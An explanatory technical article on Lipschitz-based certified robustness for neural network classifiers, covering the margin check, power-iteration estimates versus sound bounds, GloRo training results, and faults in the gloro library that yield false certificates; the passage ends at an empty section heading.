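# Sound offline Lipschitz bounds and fast training-time estimates in certified robustness

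## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that seeks to prove that a small change to an input cannot change a classifier's prediction. The classifiers here are neural networks, which take an input such as an image, compute a score for each class, and predict the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for a person to notice can greatly alter an accurate image network's scores and flip its prediction. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Random changes rarely produce one, but an attacker can find one with little computation.

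Researchers tested the first defences against known attacks, and better attacks later broke many of them, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Certified methods provide a proof instead. Some encode the whole network as a system of constraints for a solver, which takes more computation as the number of neurons grows. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The deterministic method that takes the least computation needs one ordinary run of the network and an upper limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If that limit is too low, the proof is invalid. Much of the difficulty is in computing the limit fast enough for training without making it too low.

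### Robustness and certificates

A prediction at an input x is robust at radius ε if the network predicts the same class for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, researchers commonly use radii of 0.3 and 1.58.

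A certificate is a claim that a prediction is robust at a stated radius. The certificate is false if some input within that radius of the original is classified differently. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls a certifier sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and vacuous if it certifies nothing. A vacuous certifier is therefore sound, so soundness alone does not make a certifier useful.

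A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a network that misclassifies x can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. The usual metric is therefore verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a given radius. With a sound certifier, VRA is a lower limit on the share of predictions that are both correct and robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reported a VRA of 58.4% and an accuracy under attack of 69.2% for a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a radius of 36/255. If the certificates are sound, the true share lies between these two figures.

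### The margin check

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. A Lipschitz bound is a number that someone has proved to be at least this constant. A number without that proof is an estimate, however close it may be. A bound is tight if it lies close to the constant.

The function that matters for a certificate is the margin, the gap between the winning class's score and a competitor's. Write m(x) for the margin of the winner i over a competitor j, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for m. Between x and any x′ within distance ε, the margin can fall by at most L · ε, so

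m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L · ε.

If m(x) > L · ε, the right-hand side is positive and class i still scores higher than class j at x′. If this holds for every competing class j, the prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε, so it is robust there. The check can therefore certify any radius below the smallest value of m(x)/L across the competing classes.

A large margin doesn't certify a prediction unless L is also known. Multiplying the last layer by ten leaves every prediction unchanged and makes both the margins and L ten times larger, so the radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

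There are several ways to get L for the margin, some tighter than others. One is to multiply a bound for the whole score vector by √2, since the difference between two coordinates can change by at most √2 times as much as the vector does. The check becomes m(x) > √2 · L · ε, where L is now the bound for the score vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives this form. Leino and colleagues began with a separate bound for each class's score and added the winner's to the competitor's. This assumes that the winner's score falls as fast as it can while the competitor's rises as fast as it can, but a change to the input in a single direction may not do both.

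Their tighter variant bounds the margin Lipschitz constant of each pair of classes separately. Each class score is the dot product of one row of the last weight matrix with the vector z that the earlier layers produce, plus a constant. The margin of class i over class j is therefore (w_i − w_j) · z plus a constant, where w_i and w_j are the rows for the two classes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin changes by at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ for each unit of change in z.

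Using the difference between rows can make the certified radius much larger. If the last layer consists of the rows (3, 4) and (3, 3), their lengths are 5 and 4.24, so adding the two per-class bounds gives 9.24, and the √2 method gives 9.25. The difference between the rows is (0, 1), which has length 1, so the certified radius for this pair is about nine times as large with the same weights. The extra computation is small because ten classes make 45 pairs, and each pair needs the length of one vector.

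### From one layer to a whole network

The earlier layers still need a bound. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns z into Wz + b. For two inputs z and z′, the bias cancels and the outputs differ by W(z − z′). The ratio of ‖W(z − z′)‖ to ‖z − z′‖ is at most the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Some direction attains this factor, so ‖W‖ is exactly the layer's Lipschitz constant.

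An activation function sits between linear layers. It is most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Under ReLU, two positive numbers stay the same distance apart, two negative numbers both become zero, and a positive and a negative number move closer together. Since no coordinate difference grows, the length of the difference vector cannot grow. ReLU therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and does not increase the bound.

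Layers then combine by multiplication. If the first layer stretches a difference by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁ · L₂. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, write out the result for a network of linear layers and ReLUs: the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. This is the product bound. For a pair of classes in a network with n linear layers it becomes

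L_ij = ‖w_i − w_j‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_{n−1}‖.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses this exact formula. The layer-by-layer idea dates back to the discovery of adversarial examples, when Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for an image network. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

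Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the true constant, rather than the product, is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or blocks it. For any fixed pattern of passing and blocking, the network is linear. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm over all the patterns that some input can trigger, and 30 hidden neurons allow up to about a billion patterns.

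*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) later showed that for two other common distances, even a rough approximation of the constant is hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the hardness of exact computation to every ℓp distance, a family that includes the Euclidean distance. It also showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, essentially no method does better than enumerating the network's linear pieces by brute force, even when the input has few dimensions. These results concern the worst case, and a solver may well find the exact constant of a small network. A fast method for networks in general has to return a number other than the exact constant, and it matters whether that number is above or below the constant.

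### Too low and too high

Suppose a prediction has a margin of 0.6 over the only other class with a close score, and the true Lipschitz constant of that margin is 2. The check then certifies radii up to 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. Suppose also that the network has 8 linear layers, counting the row difference as the eighth, and that the product of their norms happens to equal the true constant.

If each of the 8 norms is 1% too low, the errors compound and the product is 2 · 0.99⁸, or about 1.85. The claimed radius rises from 0.3 to about 0.325. The prediction may still be robust between those two radii, since the scores need not change at their maximum rate around this particular input, but this is unproven. If each norm is 1% too high, the product is about 2.17 and the claimed radius is about 0.277. That certificate is sound, but its radius is about 8% smaller than it would be with exact norms.

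The same errors also change which test inputs are certified at a fixed radius of 0.3, where the correct margin threshold is 0.6. The low norms reduce the threshold to about 0.554, so every input with a margin between 0.554 and 0.6 is certified without a valid proof. The high norms raise the threshold to about 0.65, and inputs with margins between 0.6 and 0.65 are no longer certified, although the correct norms would certify them. Errors compound across layers, so in a 50-layer network, norms that are each 1% too low would inflate every claimed radius by about 65%.

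Numerical error in the layers' spectral norms is one reason a computed value differs from the true Lipschitz constant. Murray notes that algorithms approximate these norms iteratively, either from below, as power iteration does, or from above, as Gram iteration does. More iterations shrink the error, down to the limit set by floating-point precision.

Multiplying the layers' norms adds a second error, which no number of steps removes. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, and the second layer keeps the first coordinate and doubles the second. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they double each coordinate only once, so the true constant is 2. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most becomes, after the activation, the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analyzed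 an idealized case with random, unrelated directions and a single dominant direction in each layer. In that case, each activation layer cuts the attainable stretch by a factor of about π, and for five linear layers the product bound is roughly 100 times larger than a tighter bound of their own. They present this as the best improvement one could hope for, and real layers are neither random nor unrelated.

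This slack always raises the bound, so it doesn't affect soundness, and it can even hide an error that lowers the bound. In the two-layer example, norms that are 1% too low give a product of 3.92, which is still far above 2, so the certificates happen to remain true. Training for robustness reduces the slack, because it rewards networks whose product bound is small and close to the real rate of change. For an MNIST network that Leino and colleagues trained this way, an optimizer found a rate of change at 83% of the product bound, so the slack is at most 17% of the bound. Nobody can use this slack in a proof without first knowing its size, which would require a better bound.

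### When to compute the bound

A network's weights change at every training step, so a training method that rewards large certified radii needs a differentiable Lipschitz estimate that it can recompute thousands of times. Speed therefore matters most. During training, Leino and colleagues accepted an estimate that might not be an upper bound, because they could compute a true bound afterwards.

The weights are fixed once training ends, so a global bound, which holds over the entire input space, can be computed offline, once for each model. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network, plus a subtraction and a comparison for each competing class. In Tobler and colleagues' design, the certifier takes only the scores, the radius and the stored bounds, not the input itself.

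The remaining option is to compute a new bound for each input that holds only within the ball around it. This local bound is enough for the check, and *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses it this way. The local constant is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller, so more inputs can pass. But the bound must be recomputed for every new input, and during training, memory use grows with the batch size. Leino and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds with their global bound, while BCP, which uses local bounds, took 5.8 seconds.

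They also proved that using the global constant need not lose any certificates in principle. If local constants certify a finite set of points, another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them with its global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier, or that the product bound will be close to its global constant.

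Soundness does not depend on whether a computation runs offline. Power iteration on a finished model is offline, but its estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, however many steps it runs, so it is not a sound upper bound. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. It takes a single pass over the weights, so a training loop could compute this sound bound at every step, but the bound is very loose. For a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Frobenius norm is 31.6, and eight such layers give a product bound of 10¹² for a network whose true constant is 1. Offline computation leaves time for methods that are both sound and tight. Tobler and colleagues say they chose a slower, sound method because their program runs after training has finished.

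## Globally robust training with a fast estimate at every step

Globally robust (GloRo) training, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the margin check into the network as an extra output, ⊥, that means "not robust at radius ε". The training loss penalizes the network whenever ⊥ is the largest output, so the network's predictions must be both correct and certifiable to achieve a low loss.

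### The extra class

Suppose the network gives the scores y at an input x and predicts class j. Within radius ε, any other class i can gain at most K_ij · ε on class j, where K_ij is a Lipschitz bound for the margin between the two. The extra output is the largest of these worst cases:

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + K_ij · ε).

If y_j is still the highest score, the margin of class j over every other class i is larger than K_ij · ε, so the prediction passes the margin check. For example, with scores of 5.0, 4.2 and 1.0 and K_ij = 2 for every pair, a radius of 0.3 gives an extra output of 4.2 + 0.6 = 4.8. The first class still has the highest score, so the prediction is certified. A radius of 0.5 gives an extra output of 4.2 + 1.0 = 5.2, which exceeds 5.0, so the answer becomes ⊥.

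The method is named for a property of the extended network. If the network uses radius ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other cannot receive different ordinary classes. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so if both inputs pass the check, both must have the same class as the midpoint.

Training can use the standard cross-entropy loss, which falls as the correct class's share of the probability rises. Each label gets one more entry, a zero for ⊥, because "not robust" is never the right answer. The loss can then fall either because the correct score pulls further ahead or because K_ij shrinks. Since K_ij is a product over the layers, training to shrink it affects every weight matrix. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training produced a network with a global bound of about 12 million, and GloRo training produced one with a bound of 15.8.

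Lipschitz margin training, a 2018 method, also trained against a global bound. It added √2 · K · ε to every score except the correct one. GloRo keeps the ordinary scores unchanged and sets the extra one using the competing class closest to overtaking the top class, which avoids penalizing class boundaries far from x. In Leino and colleagues' comparison of published results on CIFAR-10, Lipschitz margin training has a VRA of 38.1% and GloRo has 58.4%.

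Every weight update changes K_ij, so the estimate has to be fast. Leino and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with eight linear layers for 800 epochs, or passes over the training data, in batches of 512. That required about 78,000 weight updates and more than half a million spectral norms. The optimizer also needs a gradient for each norm.

### Power iteration

Luo and colleagues describe power iteration, which dates from 1929, as the standard way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. For a weight matrix W it works as follows:

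1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length ‖Wv‖ is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Multiply Wv by the transpose Wᵀ, scale the result to length 1, and go back to step 2 with this new v.

One iteration multiplies v by WᵀW, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. For an m × n matrix, this takes about 2mn multiplications. A full singular value decomposition finds all the stretch factors of W (its singular values) and their directions, but takes on the order of mn·min(m, n) multiplications. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, one iteration takes about two million multiplications, while the full decomposition takes at least a billion.

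The difference is larger for convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights across the whole image. The second layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 9,216 weights, but it represents a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix with over a billion entries. Power iteration doesn't need to construct this matrix, because it can multiply by W by running the layer and by Wᵀ by running the layer's transpose. With few iterations, the extra memory is about what the network needs for one more input, whatever the batch size.

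The gradient also takes little compute, because with v held fixed, the gradient of ‖Wv‖ with respect to W is the matrix u vᵀ, where u is Wv scaled to length 1.

Leino and colleagues saved further time by storing v between updates. A single update changes the weights only slightly, so the direction that W stretched most before the update is usually a good starting point after it. A few iterations per update can then give as accurate an estimate as many iterations from a random start.

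The direction of the error follows from the definition of the spectral norm:

- Every estimate equals ‖Wv‖ for some vector v of length 1.
- The norm ‖W‖ is the maximum of ‖Wu‖ over all vectors u of length 1, so ‖Wv‖ ≤ ‖W‖.

The argument holds for any v, so apart from rounding error, an unfinished run can never return a value that is too high.

### How quickly the estimate rises

The singular values in descending order are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, so σ₁ is the spectral norm. Each iteration multiplies the component of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ² before rescaling. It therefore multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by (σ₂/σ₁)².

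For the matrix diag(1, 0.9), which keeps the first coordinate and shortens the second by a tenth, this factor is 0.81. The true norm is 1. From the start vector (1, 1), scaled to length 1, the estimates are:

| Multiplications by the Gram matrix | Estimate of the norm | Product of eight such estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.92 |
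| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The closer σ₂ is to σ₁, the more slowly v turns. For diag(1, 0.99), five iterations raise the estimate only from 0.9950 to 0.9955. The error is still below 1%, because this matrix stretches every vector by a factor of at least 0.99.

Larger errors can occur when many singular values lie moderately below the top one. For example, a matrix might have one singular value of 1 and 9,999 of 0.9. If the start vector has an equal part along each singular direction, the top direction holds one ten-thousandth of its squared length. The estimate is 0.900 at the start, 0.901 after 10 iterations, 0.933 after 20 and 0.997 after 30. For most of the first 20 iterations, the estimate barely changes, so it is hard to tell that the true norm is 1.

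The method fails if v has no component along the leading direction. On diag(1, 0.9), for example, the start vector (0, 1) gives 0.9 at every iteration. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) proves that the error tends to zero if the start vector has any component along the leading direction, and calls a random start the classical way to get one. In exact arithmetic, a random vector has such a component with probability one, but the component can be small enough to delay convergence for a long time.

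### What the 2021 experiments found

Leino and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 iterations per update and chose the smaller number when results tied. Their main networks used 5. After each epoch they ran the iteration until it converged to a tolerance of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and they computed every published VRA from these converged values.

They compared GloRo with two earlier certified training methods: KW, which bounds the network's outputs through a linear-programming relaxation, and the local-bound method BCP. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 the results were:

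| Training method | VRA | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total time | Memory per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 1.8 | 115 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 MB |
| GloRo | 58.4% | 6.9 | 800 | 1.5 hours | 3.6 MB |
| BCP | 51.3% | 47.5 | 200 | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB |
| KW | 50.9% | 516.8 | 60 | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB |

The KW timings come from a different graphics card, so the speed comparison with KW is approximate. On MNIST, GloRo reached 95.7% at a radius of 0.3, where KW reached 94.0%. At a radius of 1.58, GloRo reached 62.8% and BCP reached 47.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, GloRo reached 22.4% and BCP reached 20.1%.

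Part of the lead came from the activation function. The GloRo networks in these comparisons used MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs, whereas KW and BCP used ReLU. Both activations have a Lipschitz constant of 1. With ReLU, GloRo's VRA on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.0%, about the same as BCP's, although training still took much less computation. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because by 2025 Tobler and colleagues could cite a VRA of 78.1% for the best CIFAR-10 networks at nearly the same radius.

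### Whether "converged" means "sound"

A converged value is still an estimate from below. If each of eight norms were within 1 × 10⁻⁵ of its true value, the product would be less than 0.01% too low, and multiplying it by 1.0001 would correct the error. But a stopping test usually measures only the change between successive values, not the remaining error.

In the example with 10,000 singular values, the first two estimates differ by about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. A stopping test with a tolerance of 1 × 10⁻⁵ would stop there and return 0.900, which is 10% too low. Real layers rarely have such neat singular values, and a vector stored from training starts much closer to the top singular direction than the starting vector in this example.

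However, storing the vector has its own risk. Suppose a layer was diag(1, 0.9) for long enough that the stored vector v became (1, 0.000001), and training then gradually turned the layer into diag(0.99, 1). The second direction is now the top one, but v has almost no component along it. The two components would take about 690 iterations to become equal. Until v turns toward the second direction, the estimate stays near 0.99 and changes so little that the stopping test passes immediately.

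No fixed start vector can remove this problem for all matrices. *Perspectives on information-based complexity* explains why with the example of a matrix that leaves the start vector unchanged. Every further multiplication then returns the same vector, so more iterations give no information about larger eigenvalues in other directions.

A random start vector allows a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. According to *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (2020), Kuczyński and Woźniakowski gave a complete analysis of this case in 1992, drawing the vector uniformly from the unit sphere. *Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues* (2021) builds on their argument to bound the probability that the relative error reaches a given size. It uses a start vector with independent random entries, which makes the proof easier.

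The basic idea takes only a few lines. Let x be a random start vector of length 1, and let a be the size of its component along the top direction. After k multiplications by the Gram matrix without rescaling, the vector is at least a · ‖W‖²ᵏ long. Therefore

‖W‖ ≤ (‖(WᵀW)ᵏx‖ / a)^(1/(2k)).

The value of a is unknown but unlikely to be tiny. In n dimensions a² is 1/n on average, and *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently* (2011) proves that a² is at least δ/n with probability at least 1 − (2/π + 2) · δ^(1/3). For n = 10,000 and a 1% chance of failure, using this lower limit in place of a makes the result at most about 7% too high after 100 iterations and 1% after 650, however close the top two singular values are.

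Power iteration can produce an upper bound with 99% probability if one adds the correction and draws a new vector after training. GloRo's published procedure does neither. Leino and colleagues point out that the vectors stored in training can be used directly at test time, but the optimizer adjusted the weights in response to those vectors, so the two are not independent and the probability theorems do not apply.

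A norm that is too low would also affect the whole model, because it enlarges the radius of every certificate the model issues, and testing more inputs does not average the error away. Leino and colleagues count their deterministic guarantee as an advantage over randomized smoothing, where researchers typically accept a false certificate rate of about 0.1%. With eight layers and a 1% risk of failure for each, the risk that at least one bound fails can be as high as 8%. Brau and colleagues make the same basic objection to stopping power iteration early and recommend Gram iteration instead. The released GloRo code has separate faults that more iterations would not fix.

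### Whether a low estimate harms training

These objections concern the final certificates. For training, Leino and colleagues call the missing guarantee "inconsequential" if a true bound can still certify the finished model. This seems right about soundness, since a sound certifier is sound for any weights, though a poor estimate during training can lower VRA.

A small error should also reduce VRA only slightly. The extra output y_⊥ depends on K_ij and ε only through their product, so underestimating the product of norms by 5% gives the same y_⊥ as training with a 5% smaller radius. Leino and colleagues often trained at a larger radius than they tested, for example 1.74 instead of 1.58 on MNIST, which gives a margin of about 10%. They trained and tested their main CIFAR-10 network at the same radius, so it had no such margin.

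The objection is that the optimizer's own updates may make the estimate too low. The gradient u vᵀ reduces the stretch only along the direction that v currently tracks. Other directions can grow without penalty, and their growth lowers the loss if it widens the margins. The optimizer could train against this low estimate for a while, but not indefinitely, because a direction that overtakes the tracked one gains weight in v at every iteration, and the run to convergence after each epoch gives v more time to turn toward it.

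In an appendix, Leino and colleagues suggest that more iterations might lead to tighter bounds, but the evidence is thin. They note that they used fewer iterations on the larger datasets, where the bounds were looser. But they list 5 iterations for their main networks on every dataset, so the number of iterations can't explain why those networks' bounds were looser on Tiny-ImageNet than on MNIST. One of their ReLU networks for Tiny-ImageNet used a single iteration per update and reached a VRA of 15.6%, compared with 13.2% for a similar network trained with 5. The two also differed in their loss function and number of epochs, so this shows only that one iteration can be enough to train a competitive network.

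Tobler and colleagues came closest to checking this directly. They trained an MNIST network with eight hidden layers by the GloRo method and then certified it with sound bounds. At a radius of 0.3 they certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test inputs, and the GloRo code certified 95.76%, a difference of two inputs. If training had left a large stretch in directions that power iteration missed, the sound bounds would have been noticeably higher and the gap wider. On a CIFAR-10 network the gap in VRA was larger, at 0.22 percentage points, though some of that may come from slack in the sound bounds. Both comparisons use the network after training, so they don't show how far the quick estimates fell short during training, which could be measured by recording the quick and converged values side by side at that stage. They also don't show whether better estimates would have led to better weights, which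 could be tested by repeating the training with different iteration counts.

In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) applied a GloRo-style method to a network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. The network has no classes, so they replaced the extra output with a penalty that grows with the square of the product of the layers' Lipschitz values. They ran 10 power iterations per weight matrix at every training step. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning reduced the product for their largest decoder from 215.6 to 25.5.

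Le and colleagues computed their certificates after training using bound propagation, not that product. Bound propagation carries a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and returns a range that contains every possible output. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the certified limit on the mean reconstruction error fell from above 1, which is useless, to 0.08. An estimate that was too low during training could have made this limit looser but not false.

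## False certificates from the reference implementation

The inventors of GloRo training released gloro, an open-source library that trains networks and certifies their outputs. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the library that produce false certificates: a small constant in the normalisation step, a mistake in the handling of tied scores, and the limited range of 32-bit numbers. None of these faults comes from stopping power iteration too early. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated each one on a toy network with two or three weights, and the first two on image classifiers as well.

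### The constant added during normalisation

When the library rescales v during power iteration, it divides by ‖v‖ + 10⁻⁹ instead of ‖v‖ to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a norm near 1, the added constant makes v too short by about one part in a billion, which is harmless.

The added constant, 10⁻⁹, matters when the weights are small. Take a layer with a single weight w and a vector v of length s. Multiplying by the Gram matrix changes the length to w²s, and the division makes it w²s / (w²s + 10⁻⁹). If w is 10⁻⁵, w² is only a tenth of the constant, so a vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.09, then 0.009, and continues to shrink about tenfold per iteration. The threshold is w² = 10⁻⁹, or a norm of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Above it, the length of v settles at 1 − 10⁻⁹/w², and below it, v shrinks towards zero. In a larger layer, the spectral norm replaces w once v points along the top singular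 vector.

The toy network has one input, a first layer with the weight 10⁻⁵, and a second layer with the weights 1 and −1. The first layer's true norm is 10⁻⁵, but the library estimated it as about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶. The reported value agrees to four digits with a calculation that runs four iterations and adds 10⁻⁹ to ‖v‖² in the final division. Without that added term, a shorter v should not lower the estimate, because the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ does not depend on the length of v. If the code matches this calculation, a fifth iteration would increase the error by lowering the estimate to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

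The true Lipschitz constant of this network's margin is 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the library computed 1.887 × 10⁻⁵. The network predicts one class for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. An input of 0.97 has a margin of 1.94 × 10⁻⁵, so the library certifies it at radius 1. The certificate is false because the network assigns −0.02, which is only 0.99 away, to the other class.

### The rescaled MNIST model

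Anyone who controls the weights can make the 6% error on the toy network much larger. Halving all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and doubling those in the next leaves every prediction unchanged, because ReLU passes on exactly half the signal and the next layer restores it. The product bound also stays the same, since one norm halves and the other doubles. After 15 repetitions, a layer that started with a norm of 1 is below the tipping point.

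Tobler and colleagues trained a non-robust MNIST model with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly rescaled its last two layers in this way. The library uses power iteration for every layer except the last, where it measures the differences between rows directly. It therefore counted the large weights of the last layer in full but severely underestimated the layer before it, so the resulting Lipschitz values were far too small.

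At a radius of 1.58, the library reported a VRA of 98.42%, so it certified almost every correct prediction. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's documentation for the library, *gloro*, lists a best VRA of 62.8% at this radius, from a network trained to be robust. Tobler and colleagues then attacked the rescaled model and found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the certified test points. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 test points (about 13%) can therefore be robust.

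The threat is an untrusted supplier who posts a model online and claims that it is accurate and robust. A careful recipient checks the claim by running the GloRo certifier, which appears to confirm it. The supplier needs control of only the weights, not the recipient's software or test data. A VRA of 98.42% might make an expert suspicious because it is so far above the best published result, but the supplier could presumably tune the rescaling to get a more believable figure.

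Tobler and colleagues add that the false certificates can survive even if the recipient trains the model further with the GloRo method. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because it comes from toy networks, with training examples chosen so that the weights never change. Training an MNIST model on ordinary data would change its weights and might bring the small layer back above the tipping point.

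### Tied scores

The tie error is in the margin check, so it can occur even when every norm is correct. When computing the extra output y_⊥, the library should leave out only the predicted class j, but it leaves out every class whose score equals y_j. This changes the result only when another class ties with j, in which case the library leaves out the class closest to overtaking j.

Suppose the scores are 5, 5 and 1, every K_ij is 2 and the radius is 0.3. The correct extra output is 5 + 0.6 = 5.6, which exceeds the top score, so the prediction fails the check. The library drops both top classes and computes 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the prediction passes. If all the scores are equal, no competitor remains, so the extra output is minus infinity and the library certifies the prediction at any radius.

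The toy network for this fault has a weight of 0.9 in its first layer and, as before, weights of 1 and −1 in its second. An input of 0 gives both classes a score of 0, so it lies on the decision boundary and is not robust at any positive radius. The extra output should be 1.8ε, but the library computed minus infinity.

To exploit the error, an attacker must be able to choose the input. In the attack that Tobler and colleagues tested, the attacker also knows the network's architecture and weights, and uses gradient descent to search for an input that brings every score to zero. For networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a set of small clothing images), they found inputs that the library certified at any radius.

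An attacker can find a false certificate for these networks without the search. The networks have no bias terms, so an all-zero input stays zero through every layer and produces a tie between all the classes. The certificate for that input is false at every positive radius. Multiplying an image by a small positive number multiplies all its scores by the same number, so its class doesn't change. Very dim images of every digit therefore lie arbitrarily close to the all-zero input, and the network still assigns them to different classes.

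Exact ties should be rare on ordinary images, so this error probably has almost no effect on a reported VRA. It matters more for a system that accepts inputs from strangers and acts automatically on any certified prediction, because an attacker can get a certificate for an input that may not resemble anything recognizable.

### Weights too small for 32-bit numbers

The third fault is underflow, which happens when a computer rounds a very small number to zero. Tobler and colleagues built a single-layer network with two weights, t and −t, where t is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format stores at full precision. The network's margin has a true Lipschitz constant of 2t, or about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸.

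Computing a vector's length involves squaring its entries, and the square of 2t is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Even at reduced precision, the format cannot store a positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the square becomes zero. The library returned a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would mean that no change to the input can change the scores. It then certified all outputs at all radii, although the network changes its prediction whenever the input changes sign.

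GloRo training did not repair the network. Tobler and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs on two examples, t and −t. The scores for both underflowed to zero, as did the gradients with respect to the weights, so the weights did not change. The threat is again a supplier who controls the weights. Tobler and colleagues say the rescaling method would work here too, but their demonstration uses only the toy network.

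### Which faults a sound bound removes

Together with power iteration's tendency to err from below, the library has four separate sources of false certificates:

| Source of the error | Kind | Who can exploit it | Does a sound computation of the norms remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration stops below the true norm | Direction of error | Supplier of the weights | Yes |
| Constant of 10⁻⁹ in the normalisation | Programming mistake | Supplier of the weights | Yes |
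| Tied competitors left out of the check | Programming mistake | Supplier of the input | No |
| Squares of tiny weights become zero | Machine arithmetic | Supplier of the weights | Yes, if the computation allows for rounding |

These kinds of error need different fixes. More iterations help only with power iteration's own error. Exact arithmetic would prevent underflow, but both programming mistakes would remain because the code would still compute the wrong formula.

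Only the direction of error can cause false certificates without an attacker or unusual weights. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) states a belief that power iteration is likely to converge slowly on trained Lipschitz networks, because training optimizes them "against" it. Tobler and colleagues' comparison with sound bounds on MNIST suggests that the effect can be very small.

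A sound computation of the norms replaces all of power iteration, including the faulty normalisation, so the rescaled MNIST model would lose its false certificates. Tied scores would remain a problem, because the library would still certify the scores 5, 5 and 1 at a radius of 0.3 even if every K_ij were exact. Fixing this requires a separate change to the check, so that it excludes class j by its index instead of its score.

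Underflow needs more care, because it can make a method that is sound on paper return too low a value. Gram iteration also squares the weights, so a plain 32-bit version could return 0 for the same toy network. Tobler and colleagues avoid this in their verified certifier by computing with exact fractions. For the toy network, the certifier gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is sound but about 3 × 10²⁶ times the true constant. The bound is this loose because the certifier's square-root routine stops when its steps fall below 10⁻¹¹. The looseness hardly matters in practice, since nobody needs to certify a network with such weights.

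Exact norms also don't account for rounding when the network itself runs. Murray shows that a supplier can exploit this rounding even against the verified certifier.

These faults give little reason to doubt the published GloRo results. A normally trained layer has a norm far above 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the close agreement with sound bounds on Tobler and colleagues' own GloRo-trained networks would be unlikely if the faults affected ordinary models. Tobler and colleagues conclude that the library is good enough for training, but that a verified certifier should issue the certificates when safety or security depends on them. That seems right for someone who trains a network from their own starting weights, but someone who receives another person's weights has more reason to distrust the library's figures.

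### Whether the developers have fixed the faults

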